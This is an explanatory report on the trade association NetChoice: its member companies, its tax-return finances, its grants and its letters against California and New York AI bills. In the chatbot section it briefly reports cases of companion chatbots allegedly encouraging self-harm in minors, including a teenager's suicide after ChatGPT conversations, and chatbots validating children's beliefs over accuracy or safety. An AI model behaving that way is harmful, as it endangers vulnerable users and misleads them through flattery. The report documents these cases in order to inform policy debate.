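# NetChoice: its member companies, its money and its opposition to state AI laws

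## What NetChoice is and who belongs to it

NetChoice is a trade association in Washington, D.C., whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon. It lobbies against state laws that regulate the internet and, increasingly, artificial intelligence, and sues to block them. It started in 2001 as a small group for online businesses and took in about $22.6 million in 2024. Critics call it a front for its largest members, though whether that is fair depends partly on what kind of organization it is and who pays for membership.

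### Trade associations and the tax code

A trade association represents the shared interests of its member companies to lawmakers, courts and the public. Members pay dues, which the association spends on lobbyists, lawyers and publicity under its own name. Competitors often join the same association because a rule that raises costs for all of them gives them all a reason to oppose it.

NetChoice is a 501(c)(6) nonprofit, according to *Declaration of Bartlett Cleland*, a statement by its general counsel filed with a federal court in California (Cleland, 2024). The number refers to the section of the US tax code for business leagues. A business league pays no income tax on its dues and may lobby without limit, whereas a charity can lose its status if lobbying becomes a substantial part of its work. A league may not pay out profits to its members, who generally cannot deduct the share of their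 dues spent on lobbying.

Every year NetChoice must also file a Form 990, the public return in which a US tax-exempt body reports its income, spending, executive pay, directors and grants to other organisations. The form does not break down dues by company, and a business league may leave its contributors' names out of the public copy. The 2024 return therefore gives the $22.6 million but does not show how much of it came from Meta.

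Members pay NetChoice and also help set its agenda. Cleland described working with the chief executive, the board and the members to choose its legislative and regulatory priorities. This is ordinary for a trade association, and it makes the member list a fair first guide to the issues NetChoice will take up.

### From sales tax to the Supreme Court

The timeline on NetChoice's *About Us* page begins with a coalition of online businesses "facing barriers to e-commerce". Many of its early fights were over old state rules that hindered sales across state lines. NetChoice helped the Federal Trade Commission organise a task force on such barriers, and it joined a brief in the Supreme Court case that ended Michigan's ban on interstate wine shipments. It later sued South Dakota, Massachusetts, Wyoming, Indiana, Ohio and Tennessee over laws that made out-of-state sellers collect sales tax. The Supreme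 Court settled that question in the states' favour in 2018.

Domain names were NetChoice's other long-running concern. Its president, Steve DelBianco, became a vice chair of the business group within ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system. He testified at five congressional hearings while the US government was handing over its role in that system.

Before 2021, besides the sales tax cases, NetChoice had sued Maine over a law on how minors could use online services, which the state repealed in 2010. Its lawsuits grew in scale and turned to content moderation in 2021, when it challenged laws in Florida and Texas together with the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an older technology trade group. Florida's law stopped large platforms from removing political candidates, and Texas's stopped them from moderating posts by viewpoint. Both cases reached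 the Supreme Court. By February 2024 NetChoice had won temporary blocks on social media laws in five states, according to Marketplace's *How NetChoice became Big Tech's ally against social media regulation* (2024). Isaiah Poritz, a Bloomberg Law reporter interviewed for that programme, called NetChoice "Silicon Valley's attack dog". It was still suing states in November 2026, when it challenged a Vermont law on how websites treat minors, as Sugue reported in *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (2026).

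NetChoice says it files so many lawsuits because lobbying often comes too late. Carl Szabo, then its general counsel, told Poritz that lawsuits were a last resort, but that a state legislature can turn a bill into law within a week.

A rival trade group, the Internet Association, also shut down at the end of 2021. Google, Amazon, eBay and Facebook had founded it in 2012, and for most of a decade it was the industry's main representative in Washington. By the time it closed, it was short of money and had lost the support of Microsoft and Uber. Poritz attributed the break-up to antitrust, which had set Google against companies such as Yelp that depend on its search results. Both explanations could be true, since members who disagree about the main issue have little reason to keep paying.

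Poritz said NetChoice filled the gap left by the Internet Association, and the two groups' membership lists support his account. Airbnb, Amazon, eBay, Etsy, Expedia, Facebook (now Meta), Google, Netflix and PayPal had all belonged to the Internet Association, and all nine are on the list of NetChoice members that Cleland gave the court in 2024. But the Internet Association had backed some regulation, notably federal net neutrality rules, while Poritz described NetChoice as libertarian or free-market in its legal positions and unusually willing to pick public fights, which lets companies that would rather not argue about child safety themselves leave it to NetChoice.

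### The members

NetChoice displays its members as logos on its website, and written lists of them differ. Court papers are the most reliable evidence of who belongs. An association can sue on its members' behalf only if at least one of them could have sued alone, so NetChoice has to tell the court which members a law affects, and a wrong name could damage its case.

Cleland's list from November 2024 has 37 names. By January 2026 the roster had lost several of them, including Alibaba.com, Lime and Yahoo, and had gained Automattic, Discord, Duolingo, EarnIn, Hims & Hers, JPMorgan Chase and OpenAI. The January list also omits Google and Pinterest, though neither appears to have left. NetChoice's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in Minnesota on 24 June, names Pinterest, Google's YouTube, Reddit and TikTok as members. The table combines the January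 roster with the members in that complaint.

| Business | Members named in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Social media and forums | Automattic (owner of Tumblr), Discord, Dreamwidth, Meta, Nextdoor, Pinterest, Reddit, Snap, TikTok, X, YouTube |
| Shopping, resale and tickets | Amazon, eBay, Etsy, OfferUp, StubHub |
| Travel and lodging | Airbnb, Expedia, HomeAway, Hotels.com, Orbitz, Travel Tech Association, Travelocity, Trivago, Vrbo |
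| Transport, delivery and rentals | Lyft, Swimply, Turo, Waymo, Wing |
| Finance | EarnIn, JPMorgan Chase, PayPal |
| Entertainment, education and health | Duolingo, Hims & Hers, Netflix, PrizePicks |
| AI and voice security | OpenAI, Pindrop |

The 39 names on NetChoice's membership list represent only about thirty separate businesses, one of which, the Travel Tech Association, is itself a trade group. Seven of the nine travel entries are brands of one company, Expedia Group, and YouTube, Waymo and Wing all belong to Google's parent, Alphabet.

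AI developers are a minority of NetChoice's members, but they include its largest companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI train large general-purpose AI models, and Amazon and Google also rent out computing power to other developers. X includes Grok, a chatbot from xAI, which bought X in 2025. Snap and Meta have put chatbots into their messaging apps. Waymo's driverless cars and Wing's delivery drones run on more specialised AI, and Pindrop sells software that detects cloned voices. AI laws affect most of the other members, such as Etsy and Turo, mainly as users of the technology.

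Four AI and computing companies need separate treatment, because readers may expect to find all of them here.

- **OpenAI** was not on Cleland's list in 2024 and was on the roster by January 2026. The Minnesota complaint does not mention it, which means little: that complaint names only the members whose services a social media law would cover.
- **Anthropic** is on neither list. NetChoice did file a brief urging a federal appeals court to take up Anthropic's appeal in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case brought by authors, but a trade association can back a company that pays it nothing.
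- **Microsoft** is also missing from both lists, although it once belonged to the Internet Association.
- **Apple** belongs to the CCIA and not to NetChoice, as Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported in December 2025.

### How TikTok left and came back

TikTok joined NetChoice in 2019, and NetChoice defended it against state attempts to ban the app. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or have it banned in the United States. In early May NetChoice removed TikTok from its list of members.

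Politico reported why NetChoice cut ties with TikTok, and other outlets repeated its account. Tubefilter's *Facing Congressional pressure, an influential advocacy group ends its relationship with TikTok* (2024) cites two people familiar with the matter, who blame pressure from the office of Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader. Muffett's *US Government forces NetChoice tech lobby group to eject TikTok* quotes a third source, who said that nobody made a threat, but that NetChoice decided to cut ties after hearing that the House's Select Committee on China would be investigating groups associated with TikTok. A TikTok spokesperson condemned "brazen efforts" by Congress to intimidate private organisations. The Antiwar.com article *Congress Targets TikTok's Allies Ahead of Legal Battle* treats a statement from Scalise's representative as confirmation, but the site is openly partisan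 and its wording is stronger than Politico's.

All of this comes from one news report and its unnamed sources, so the exact nature of the pressure remains uncertain. In both versions, NetChoice dropped a member it had been defending because the member had become a liability in Congress.

Politicians have also put pressure on NetChoice's funders. The Media Law Resource Center (2024), an association of media lawyers, quoted Senator Marsha Blackburn demanding to know whether a company would stop funding NetChoice and three other groups that opposed her children's safety bill. The center compared both episodes to *NRA v. Vullo*, a May 2024 Supreme Court ruling against officials who pressure third parties in order to punish someone's speech. The center thought that Blackburn's remarks were probably lawful and that the reported pressure from Scalise's office deserved a closer look. NetChoice now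 cites *Vullo* in the Minnesota case.

TikTok had rejoined NetChoice by the spring of 2026. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in Nebraska on 14 May, lists it as a member, and the Minnesota filing names both TikTok Inc. and a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture. ByteDance had spun off the app's US operations into that venture in January, according to a letter to the company from Markey (2026), a Democratic senator. Fortune (2025) reported that the terms gave Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX 15% each, left ByteDance with 19.9% and gave the venture a board with an American majority. The dates suggest, but do not establish, that the new owners made TikTok safe to associate with again.

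### Leadership and stated principles

DelBianco was still president and chief executive in August 2026. The staff list then also showed Amy Bos as vice president of government affairs, Zach Lilly as director of government affairs and Patrick Hedger as director of policy. Paul Taske ran the NetChoice Litigation Center, which handles the lawsuits, and Cleland had long since replaced Szabo as general counsel. The board included Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for much of what their users post.

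NetChoice says its mission is to make the internet "safe for free enterprise and free expression", and it lists three principles. Under "Choice", it holds that consumers know best which products they need. Under "Limited Government", it credits the internet's success to "light-touch regulation". Under "Competition", it points to the abundance of online services. The wording varies with the audience. *Testimony in Opposition* (Bos, 2026), written for a Washington State Senate committee, stressed the value and convenience that internet business models bring to consumers. The Nebraska complaint states more bluntly that NetChoice "serves the interests of its members".

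Hedger applies the same principles to AI in his policy work. In a comment to the White House science office, NetChoice (2025) objected even to the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had made under President Biden, arguing that such commitments may be voluntary in little more than name when the government has so much leverage over companies. In a later comment to the Federal Trade Commission, NetChoice (2026) described itself as "strongly and publicly supportive" of the Trump administration's drive for American dominance in AI.

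NetChoice has opposed measures from both parties. The Texas and Florida laws of 2021 came from Republicans, and NetChoice told Poritz that its conservative credentials helped when it lobbied against bills of that kind. It has used the same free speech arguments to fight Democratic California over children's privacy.

NetChoice has made exceptions to its support for limited government. Its timeline lists a thirty-state campaign for new laws on access to dead users' online accounts, and work on Virginia legislation that guarantees people the right to transfer event tickets. Such a ticket law restricts what venues and original sellers can do with their own product, and it helps StubHub, a NetChoice member whose business is ticket resale.

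## What tax returns and company disclosures show about money and control

NetChoice was a small organisation for most of its history. In 2019 it took in $2.2 million, less than it paid a single law firm in 2024. By 2022 its income had reached $34.1 million. The table gives rounded figures from its Forms 990. The figures up to 2023 come from ProPublica's *Netchoice* page, part of the news organisation's database of nonprofit tax returns. The 2024 figures come from the return itself, which is reproduced line by line on the website Siviq.

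| Year | Revenue ($m) | Spending ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 2018 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2019 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 2020 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 2021 | 14.6 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| 2022 | 34.1 | 31.6 | 5.9 |
| 2023 | 15.3 | 13.2 | 8.0 |
| 2024 | 22.6 | 21.5 | 9.2 |

Income more than quadrupled in 2021, the year the Internet Association shut down and NetChoice sued Florida and Texas. The 2022 peak is harder to explain, because a Form 990 doesn't include reasons for changes in income. Antitrust legislation is one plausible cause. Congress was then considering the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products, and the Open App Markets Act, which targeted app stores. NetChoice's lobbyists reported working on both, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by NetChoice*. Neither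 bill passed, and NetChoice's income fell by more than half the next year. The timing is consistent with the antitrust explanation, but a year of expensive lawsuits could also account for the peak.

Little of the 2022 money, about $2.1 million, went to staff salaries. NetChoice may also have given $2.11 million to the 45Committee, a conservative political group, which would be more than three times its largest grant in 2024. The grant appears in Kindora's *Netchoice* profile, which an aggregator compiled from tax data, and seems to belong to the 2022 return.

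In late September 2026, Kindora's newest figures still came from NetChoice's 2024 return. NetChoice was not necessarily late with its 2025 return. The IRS received the previous few in September or October, according to Cause IQ, another database of nonprofits, and public databases take time to add new returns.

The revenue NetChoice reports for a year can also differ from the money it received that year. It began 2024 with $7.65 million of deferred revenue, which is money paid in advance for a later period. By December the balance had fallen to $5.36 million, so some of the income it reported for 2024 was probably cash it received in 2023.

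### Dues and other contributions in 2024

NetChoice received $22.2 million from its supporters in 2024, nearly all of its income for the year. It reported this on the revenue page of its 2024 tax return as $2.8 million in membership dues and $19.4 million in other contributions. But on Schedule C, which covers lobbying and political activity, it reported the whole amount as dues, assessments and similar amounts from members.

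Both entries could be right if members pay a modest subscription plus larger sums for a lawsuit or a campaign in a particular state. But the $19.4 million might include money from non-members, in which case the Schedule C entry is wrong.

The dues alone are too small to give anyone much control over NetChoice. Divided evenly among the 37 names on Cleland's 2024 list, they come to about $76,000 each, a trivial sum for Amazon. The other contributions are seven times the total dues, and the return does not show whether they came from a few companies or many.

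NetChoice seems to have filled in the return carelessly. It entered the same figure, $7,500,186, both as non-deductible lobbying and political costs and as spending on political campaigns. Lobbying fees account for most of that sum, so the campaign entry is probably a mistake, but the return doesn't show whether NetChoice spent anything on elections. NetChoice also reported that substantially all of its members' dues were non-deductible, although the $7.5 million it entered as non-deductible costs is only a third of those dues. No outside accountant audited or reviewed the accounts. DelBianco and five of his colleagues each have the same salary, to the dollar, in the 2022 and 2023 returns, as ProPublica extracts them.

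### Lobbyists and lawyers

NetChoice spent $21.5 million in 2024, including $6.4 million on outside lobbyists and $5.9 million on outside lawyers. Pay and benefits for its 12 employees came to $2.7 million, about an eighth of the total. In 2019, executive pay alone was 38% of the budget. NetChoice grew mainly by hiring outside firms, so it could also shrink quickly by letting them go.

| Contractor | Service | Paid in 2024 |
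|---|---|---|
| Plus Communications | Lobbying | $3,819,372 |
| Lehotsky Keller | Legal | $2,929,035 |
| Clement & Murphy | Legal | $1,460,559 |
| Davis Wright Tremaine | Legal | $1,055,019 |
| Bedrock Advocacy | Lobbying | $1,021,046 |

The three law firms received more than 90% of the legal budget. Clement & Murphy is the firm of Paul Clement, a former US solicitor general who argued the Florida and Texas cases for NetChoice in the Supreme Court. Plus Communications received more than any of the law firms. It is a public relations firm, so its "lobbying services" may have been mostly publicity.

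Minkin (2025), in *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration After Spending Record Sums*, an analysis for the political reform group Issue One, found that NetChoice disclosed a record $677,500 of federal lobbying in 2024. That is only about a tenth of the lobbying fees on the tax return.

The two figures measure different things. Federal lobbying reports cover contacts with Congress and senior federal officials, and the work supporting those contacts. The Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's Lobbying Web* (2026), a database critical of Big Tech and built on the federal reports, omits state and local lobbying, think tanks and litigation. The tax return also covers lobbying of state legislatures and, under the tax rules, advertising that urges the public to support or oppose a bill. Most of NetChoice's lobbying money therefore probably goes on state bills and publicity, although the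 return doesn't break down the spending by place. Some of the publicity was probably broadcast, since the FCC's *Political Files*, where broadcasters log orders for political advertising, list several orders under the name "Net Choice" for December 2024.

State records do little to fill the gap:

- **Wisconsin:** State of Wisconsin lobbying records show that NetChoice took an interest in a 2024 bill on state agencies' use of AI.
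- **Virginia:** NetChoice followed children's privacy bills. VPAP, which tracks money in the state's politics, lists DelBianco and Bos as its lobbyists and its total expenses as $0.
- **California:** CalMatters, a news site, lists payments to politicians of $196.88 in all, for dinners with two legislators in February 2023.

None of these amounts comes close to the $3.8 million that went to Plus Communications. Anyone relying on federal or state lobbying disclosures would greatly underestimate NetChoice's spending.

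NetChoice has since cut its federal lobbying spending, from $110,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $60,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) shows that it spent $60,000 again in the second quarter, when Meta spent nearly $6 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. The biggest members can afford their own lobbyists in Congress and need NetChoice less there.

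S-3 Group, an outside firm, may account for all of that second-quarter spending, since it reported $60,000 from NetChoice in its filing with the U.S. Senate (2026). The issues it listed included AI, children's online safety, Section 230 and antitrust. One of its four lobbyists on the account, Matt Bravo, used to run floor operations for Steve Scalise, whose office reportedly pressed NetChoice to drop TikTok.

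### Why the payers are anonymous

Tax-exempt bodies report their large contributors on Schedule B of the Form 990. Since 2020, business leagues have not had to name those contributors even to the IRS, but they generally still have to list the size of each large contribution. NetChoice's 2024 return omits the amounts because NetChoice marked Schedule B as not required. That answer seems inconsistent with its $19.4 million of "other contributions". A list of amounts, even without names, would have shown whether a few companies pay for most of NetChoice's work.

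Some of NetChoice's funders disclose more than it does. Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* lists the trade associations, think tanks and other groups that received $10,000 or more through its Public Policy Office that year. The list includes NetChoice and several hundred others. Amazon writes that many of these groups "engage in indirect lobbying on behalf of the Company", meaning that they talk to policymakers about issues important to their members. It adds that it may not agree with every position these groups take.

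Amazon's admission is useful but limited, because it applies to "many" groups on a list that also includes universities and local chambers of commerce, and it does not single out NetChoice. Amazon reports spending about $17.7 million on federal lobbying and $9.7 million on government relations in the states and Washington, D.C., but it does not disclose how much it gave each group. Its payment to NetChoice could be $10,000 or several million dollars.

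Other large technology companies also publish lists of their trade associations, which the Tech Oversight Project used to map memberships. Such lists can confirm that a company is a member, but without amounts they don't show whether it pays basic dues or finances a lawsuit.

In 2022 NetChoice received $518,750 from the CCIA, its partner in the Florida and Texas cases, for "Cooperative Efforts on Platform Litigation", according to Cause IQ. The payment is public because the CCIA is tax-exempt and has to list its grants, whereas companies that pay NetChoice don't have to disclose their payments. The grant made up only 1.5% of NetChoice's revenue that year, but it shows that NetChoice has received money for its lawsuits from outside its membership. Some of the $19.4 million in 2024 could therefore have come from outsiders too.

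### The board and its powers

NetChoice reported four voting directors on the 2024 return, two of them independent. It also reported that it had no members or stockholders, that nobody outside the board had the power to elect directors, and that the board's decisions needed no outside approval. On this form, "members" means people or companies with governance rights in the organisation. Meta and Amazon are members of NetChoice in the everyday sense, but they have no formal vote on who leads it.

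The return lists Chris Cox and Jonathan Zuck as directors, and DelBianco, who runs the staff, also sits on the board. The fourth director is probably Gerard Adam, the chief financial officer, whom Impala's *NetChoice* profile lists as a board member. DelBianco received $531,627 in 2024, including benefits. Cox received $240,000 for an average of 7.5 hours a week, or about $615 an hour. Zuck and Adam received no pay. NetChoice has also registered someone named Chris Cox as a federal lobbyist.

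DelBianco's pay has grown much more slowly than NetChoice's budget, and very little of the added revenue has gone to him. He received about $461,000 in 2020, when revenue was a seventh of its 2024 level.

The two directors reported as independent could still have ties to the companies that fund NetChoice. The IRS test mainly concerns a director's own pay from the organisation and business dealings with it, so a Meta employee could pass. The return does not list the directors' other jobs.

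Internet Works, another internet trade group, gives its member companies formal control by letting each appoint one person to the board, according to the tax return that Siviq reproduces. NetChoice's members help set its priorities, but Cleland's statement to the court does not mention a vote. NetChoice's 2024 return refers to an executive committee that keeps minutes, but does not name anyone on it. The return contains no evidence of a committee of member companies with the power to set policy.

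Members could still have a great deal of influence without any votes. A company that supplied a quarter of the money, for example, would not need a seat on the board to have influence. In 2024 the $2.8 million of dues roughly covered the staff's pay and benefits, so the lobbyists, the lawyers and the grants all depended on the other $19.4 million. NetChoice had $9.2 million of net assets at the end of the year, equal to about five months' spending. If it lost a large payer, it could survive as a smaller organisation, but it could not keep suing states at the same rate for long.

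### Grants to other groups

NetChoice also made 30 grants in 2024, totaling about $2.36 million, up from about $1.3 million in 2023. The summary line for grants on its 2024 return shows $0, probably because NetChoice recorded the money as "sponsorship", a $2.6 million expense.

NetChoice's largest grant, $580,000, went to Patriot Voices, an advocacy group that former Republican senator Rick Santorum and his wife Karen founded in 2012. The group has campaigned against the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that would require safer default settings for children on social media. Patriot Voices raised roughly $740,000 in 2024, according to Issue One's *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts*, so NetChoice supplied more than three quarters of its income. Issue One supports the bill, but its figure for the grant matches NetChoice's tax return.

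Issue One found a similar pattern at Stop Child Predators, which has a charity and a related advocacy arm. NetChoice supplied all of the $210,000 that the advocacy arm raised in 2023, while Meta, one of NetChoice's largest members, supplied almost all of the charity's income in 2023 and 2024. Cause IQ lists the charity as the recipient of NetChoice's grant, probably by mistake, since the charity raised only about $50,000 in 2023.

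NetChoice's second-largest grant of 2024 was $365,000 to TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank. TechFreedom's total revenue that year was $1.46 million, according to ProPublica's *Techfreedom* page, so NetChoice supplied a quarter of it. TechFreedom spent more than it took in and ended the year with $131,000 in assets, too little to replace NetChoice's grant.

The money mattered less to most of the other recipients. The American Enterprise Institute received $100,000 and the Mercatus Center $10,000, and both are large institutions with many donors. Most of these groups favoured light regulation long before NetChoice had money to give, so a grant is poor evidence that NetChoice bought their opinions, though it may have paid for more staff time to express them.

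Several recipients work on AI policy, including TechFreedom, the American Enterprise Institute, the Mercatus Center, the Competitive Enterprise Institute ($125,000) and the American Legislative Exchange Council, or ALEC ($30,000), which drafts model bills for state legislators. NetChoice described every grant as general support, so the return does not show how much of the money paid for work on AI.

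Of the 30 recipients, 16 also appear on Amazon's list for 2025, including TechFreedom, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the American Enterprise Institute and the Mercatus Center. Amazon is therefore linked to these groups both directly and through NetChoice, which it helps to fund. NetChoice also gave $323,000 to ten think tanks that focus on a single state or region, such as the James Madison Institute in Florida, the Pelican Institute in Louisiana and the Libertas Institute in Utah. None of these ten is on Amazon's list.

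## What NetChoice's letters and lawsuits show about its fight against AI bills

NetChoice has fought AI bills mainly with letters and testimony, and it appears never to have sued over a law specific to AI. Most of its lawsuits concern social media, and it cites its wins when it warns legislators that an AI bill will not survive in court. The fullest record is in California, where the governor vetoed both of the AI bills that NetChoice asked him to reject in 2025.

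### California in 2024

SB 1047, a California safety bill, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. On 28 August 2024, before the Assembly had voted, NetChoice and seven other groups asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) lists the signers, who included the R Street Institute, the Bay Area Council and TechFreedom, a think tank that got a quarter of its income that year from NetChoice. The signers called harms such as mass-casualty weapons "theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real". But the economic damage was also a forecast, since no company had yet had to comply. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, after Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress had also opposed it.

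AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive AI-made content about elections. SIIA (2024), a software trade group, asked for a veto together with NetChoice, the CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber). They argued that platforms cannot reliably identify manipulated content, and that tight deadlines and fear of liability would lead them to take down truthful political speech. They preferred AB 2355, which they said held the makers of misleading content responsible.

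Newsom signed AB 2655 anyway. X and the video site Rumble challenged it in court, and NetChoice filed a brief arguing that Section 230, a federal law, overrode it. Judge John Mendez agreed in August 2025. He also struck down a second California deepfake law, this one under the First Amendment, the legal newspaper Daily Journal reported. The AB 2655 ruling is the clearest case of a court supporting NetChoice's opposition to an AI bill, though the judge relied on Section 230 and not on the free speech objection in the veto request.

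That success may not carry over to chatbots, because Section 230 covers what other people post and a chatbot produces its own text. Chris Cox, the NetChoice director who co-wrote Section 230, told the Washington Post in 2023 that the law would not protect a company whose chatbot creates illegal content.

### The letter of 29 September 2025

In *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*, a letter NetChoice sent without co-signers, Lilly (2025) asked Newsom to veto five bills. Two of them, AB 1064 and SB 7, regulated AI, and Lilly called them "more of the same" after SB 1047. The other three concerned online services more broadly: AB 56 on warning labels for social media, AB 1043 on age checks through app stores, and SB 771 on platforms' liability for content that aids hate crimes.

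AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, dealt with companion chatbots, which hold personal, continuing conversations with users. The bill would have barred companies from offering one to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit exchanges, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. The state attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, Newsday reported. Lilly argued that the bill described the harms it covered so vaguely that many companies would drop their products for children. He wrote that California would lose tools for education and mental health, and that children would turn to chatbots designed for adults.

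SB 7 would have required employers to notify workers when using AI in employment decisions and barred employers from relying on it without human review, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Lilly estimated that the bill would cost California businesses between $524 million and $1 billion a year. He predicted that only the largest employers would keep adopting AI.

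Newsom vetoed AB 1064, SB 7 and SB 771 but signed AB 56 and AB 1043. In *Gov. Newsom Slaps a Warning Label, New ID Checks on Free Speech*, NetChoice applauds the vetoes and predicts that the two signed laws will fail in court.

### How well the objections fit the bills

Lilly's complaint about vague harms is weak as he makes it, because encouraging self-harm is not a nebulous idea. He would have had a stronger case against the bill's definition of a companion chatbot. CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025), a letter that NetChoice did not sign, goes through that definition line by line. A chatbot had to simulate a "sustained humanlike relationship", remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted "emotion-based" questions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. The CCIA pointed out that the bill did not define "emotion-based",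 and that a chatbot which prompts a teenager to keep a mood journal might qualify. That seems right, but a chatbot had to meet all the conditions, so a maths tutor that never asks about feelings would probably have stayed outside the bill.

The argument about lost products is stronger. A developer can make bad responses rare but would find it very hard to show that a language model is incapable of producing one. A company that wanted to avoid penalties might therefore have shut minors out altogether. Newsom gave much the same reason for his veto, saying the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. But Lilly did not discuss the cases in which parents had blamed chatbots for harm to their children. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his family is suing OpenAI. James Steyer,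 who heads Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, responded to the veto by saying that children needed protection from "dangerous — and even deadly" chatbots.

Lilly's First Amendment objection leaves out part of the bill's rule. He wrote that AB 1064 banned companion chatbots for minors unless they could "prioritize factual accuracy". He argued that this would make the government the judge of what is true and would remove religious and other beliefs that nobody can fact-check. The clause was about flattery, and covered chatbots that could foreseeably put validating a child's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety. A chatbot could still have discussed religion under that rule, but a court might sometimes have had to decide whether the chatbot had endorsed something false. The objection is weaker than Lilly made it sound, but it still has some force. Axios' *California's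 next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that other critics raised it too.

NetChoice has at least been consistent about accuracy. In July 2026 it told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose AI policy it broadly supports, that "accuracy" is not a coherent standard to enforce because many questions have no single correct answer. It asked the agency to police only outputs that a company presents as fact. Some groups outside the industry also see chatbots as a free speech matter. FIRE, a civil liberties group, holds that the First Amendment protects both developing and using chatbots.

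The cost estimate for SB 7 came from CalChamber, which was campaigning against the bill. CalChamber published the figure in June 2025, three months before Lilly's letter and while legislators could still amend the bill. Lilly cited CalChamber in a footnote but did not explain how it had reached the number. Even if the estimate is right, it does not support his claim that the two AI bills amounted to "essentially barring the adoption of AI". Newsom criticized SB 7 more mildly, objecting to "overly broad restrictions" and "unfocused notification requirements".

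### Why the vetoes prove little about NetChoice's influence

Newsom granted three of NetChoice's five requests, including both on AI, but many others were asking for the same thing. The CCIA had sent its letter on AB 1064 ten days earlier, together with CalChamber, TechNet, the Civil Justice Association of California and CalBroadband. These groups had also offered Bauer-Kahan amendments throughout the session. Their letter went further than NetChoice's on cost, giving a worst case of $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year in lost state taxes. That estimate assumes the bill would ban most practical uses of AI in California, which is implausible for a bill about companion chatbots and minors.

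Supporters of AB 1064 blamed the industry as a whole. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) describes a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". StateScoop reported that Bauer-Kahan called it "incomprehensible" that the state did not hold Big Tech responsible for the harm its platforms cause. Wong's *State Yields on AI Laws* (2025) reports that technology companies had warned they would leave California, and that activists thought the threat had worked. Lilly made a milder argument of this kind, writing that the AI bills would signal to investors that they should send their money to other states.

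Newsom's reasons overlap with NetChoice's, but he could have found them in the CCIA's letter or come to them on his own. He also signed AB 56 and AB 1043 over NetChoice's objections. The public record doesn't show how much of an effect NetChoice had apart from everyone else.

### SB 53 and the California bills of 2026

Newsom signed SB 53 on the day NetChoice sent its letter, as the Daily Journal's *Tech groups press Newsom to veto more AI and social media bills* (2025) notes. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. It overlaps with much of SB 1047 but imposes lighter duties. NetChoice left SB 53 out of its veto request and seems to have published no letter on it, so it is unclear whether the group opposed the bill or stayed neutral. The request also left out SB 243, a milder chatbot bill that Newsom signed in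 October 2025. SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

The veto of AB 1064 delayed stricter rules by less than a year. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, a tougher chatbot law that OpenAI supported. It sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans and makes companies alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The March version of the bill also took a different approach to flattery. It restricted responses that, to keep a child engaged, validate the child's wishes so much that they are likely to impair the child's own judgement, and it had no test of factual accuracy.

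The Senate committee's April list of opponents of SB 1119 included the CCIA, TechNet and CalChamber, but not NetChoice. The Children's Advocacy Institute also opposed the bill because it thought the protections were too weak. NetChoice could have taken a position later in the session, but its campaign against AB 1064 is not evidence that it fought SB 1119.

### New York, Colorado and other states

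NetChoice opposed New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to have safety protocols against disasters such as AI-assisted bioweapons. On 12 May 2025, it signed a letter to legislative leaders with the Chamber of Progress, the Business Software Alliance, the CCIA, R Street and others. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025), the groups' main objection was to a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime", meaning duties that apply before a model has harmed anyone. This is a basic disagreement about how to handle such risks, because penalties imposed after a mass-casualty attack come too late for the victims.

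The legislature passed the bill in June. NetChoice then pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). She signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The changes gave the industry a weaker law, though NetChoice was again only one of the groups involved.

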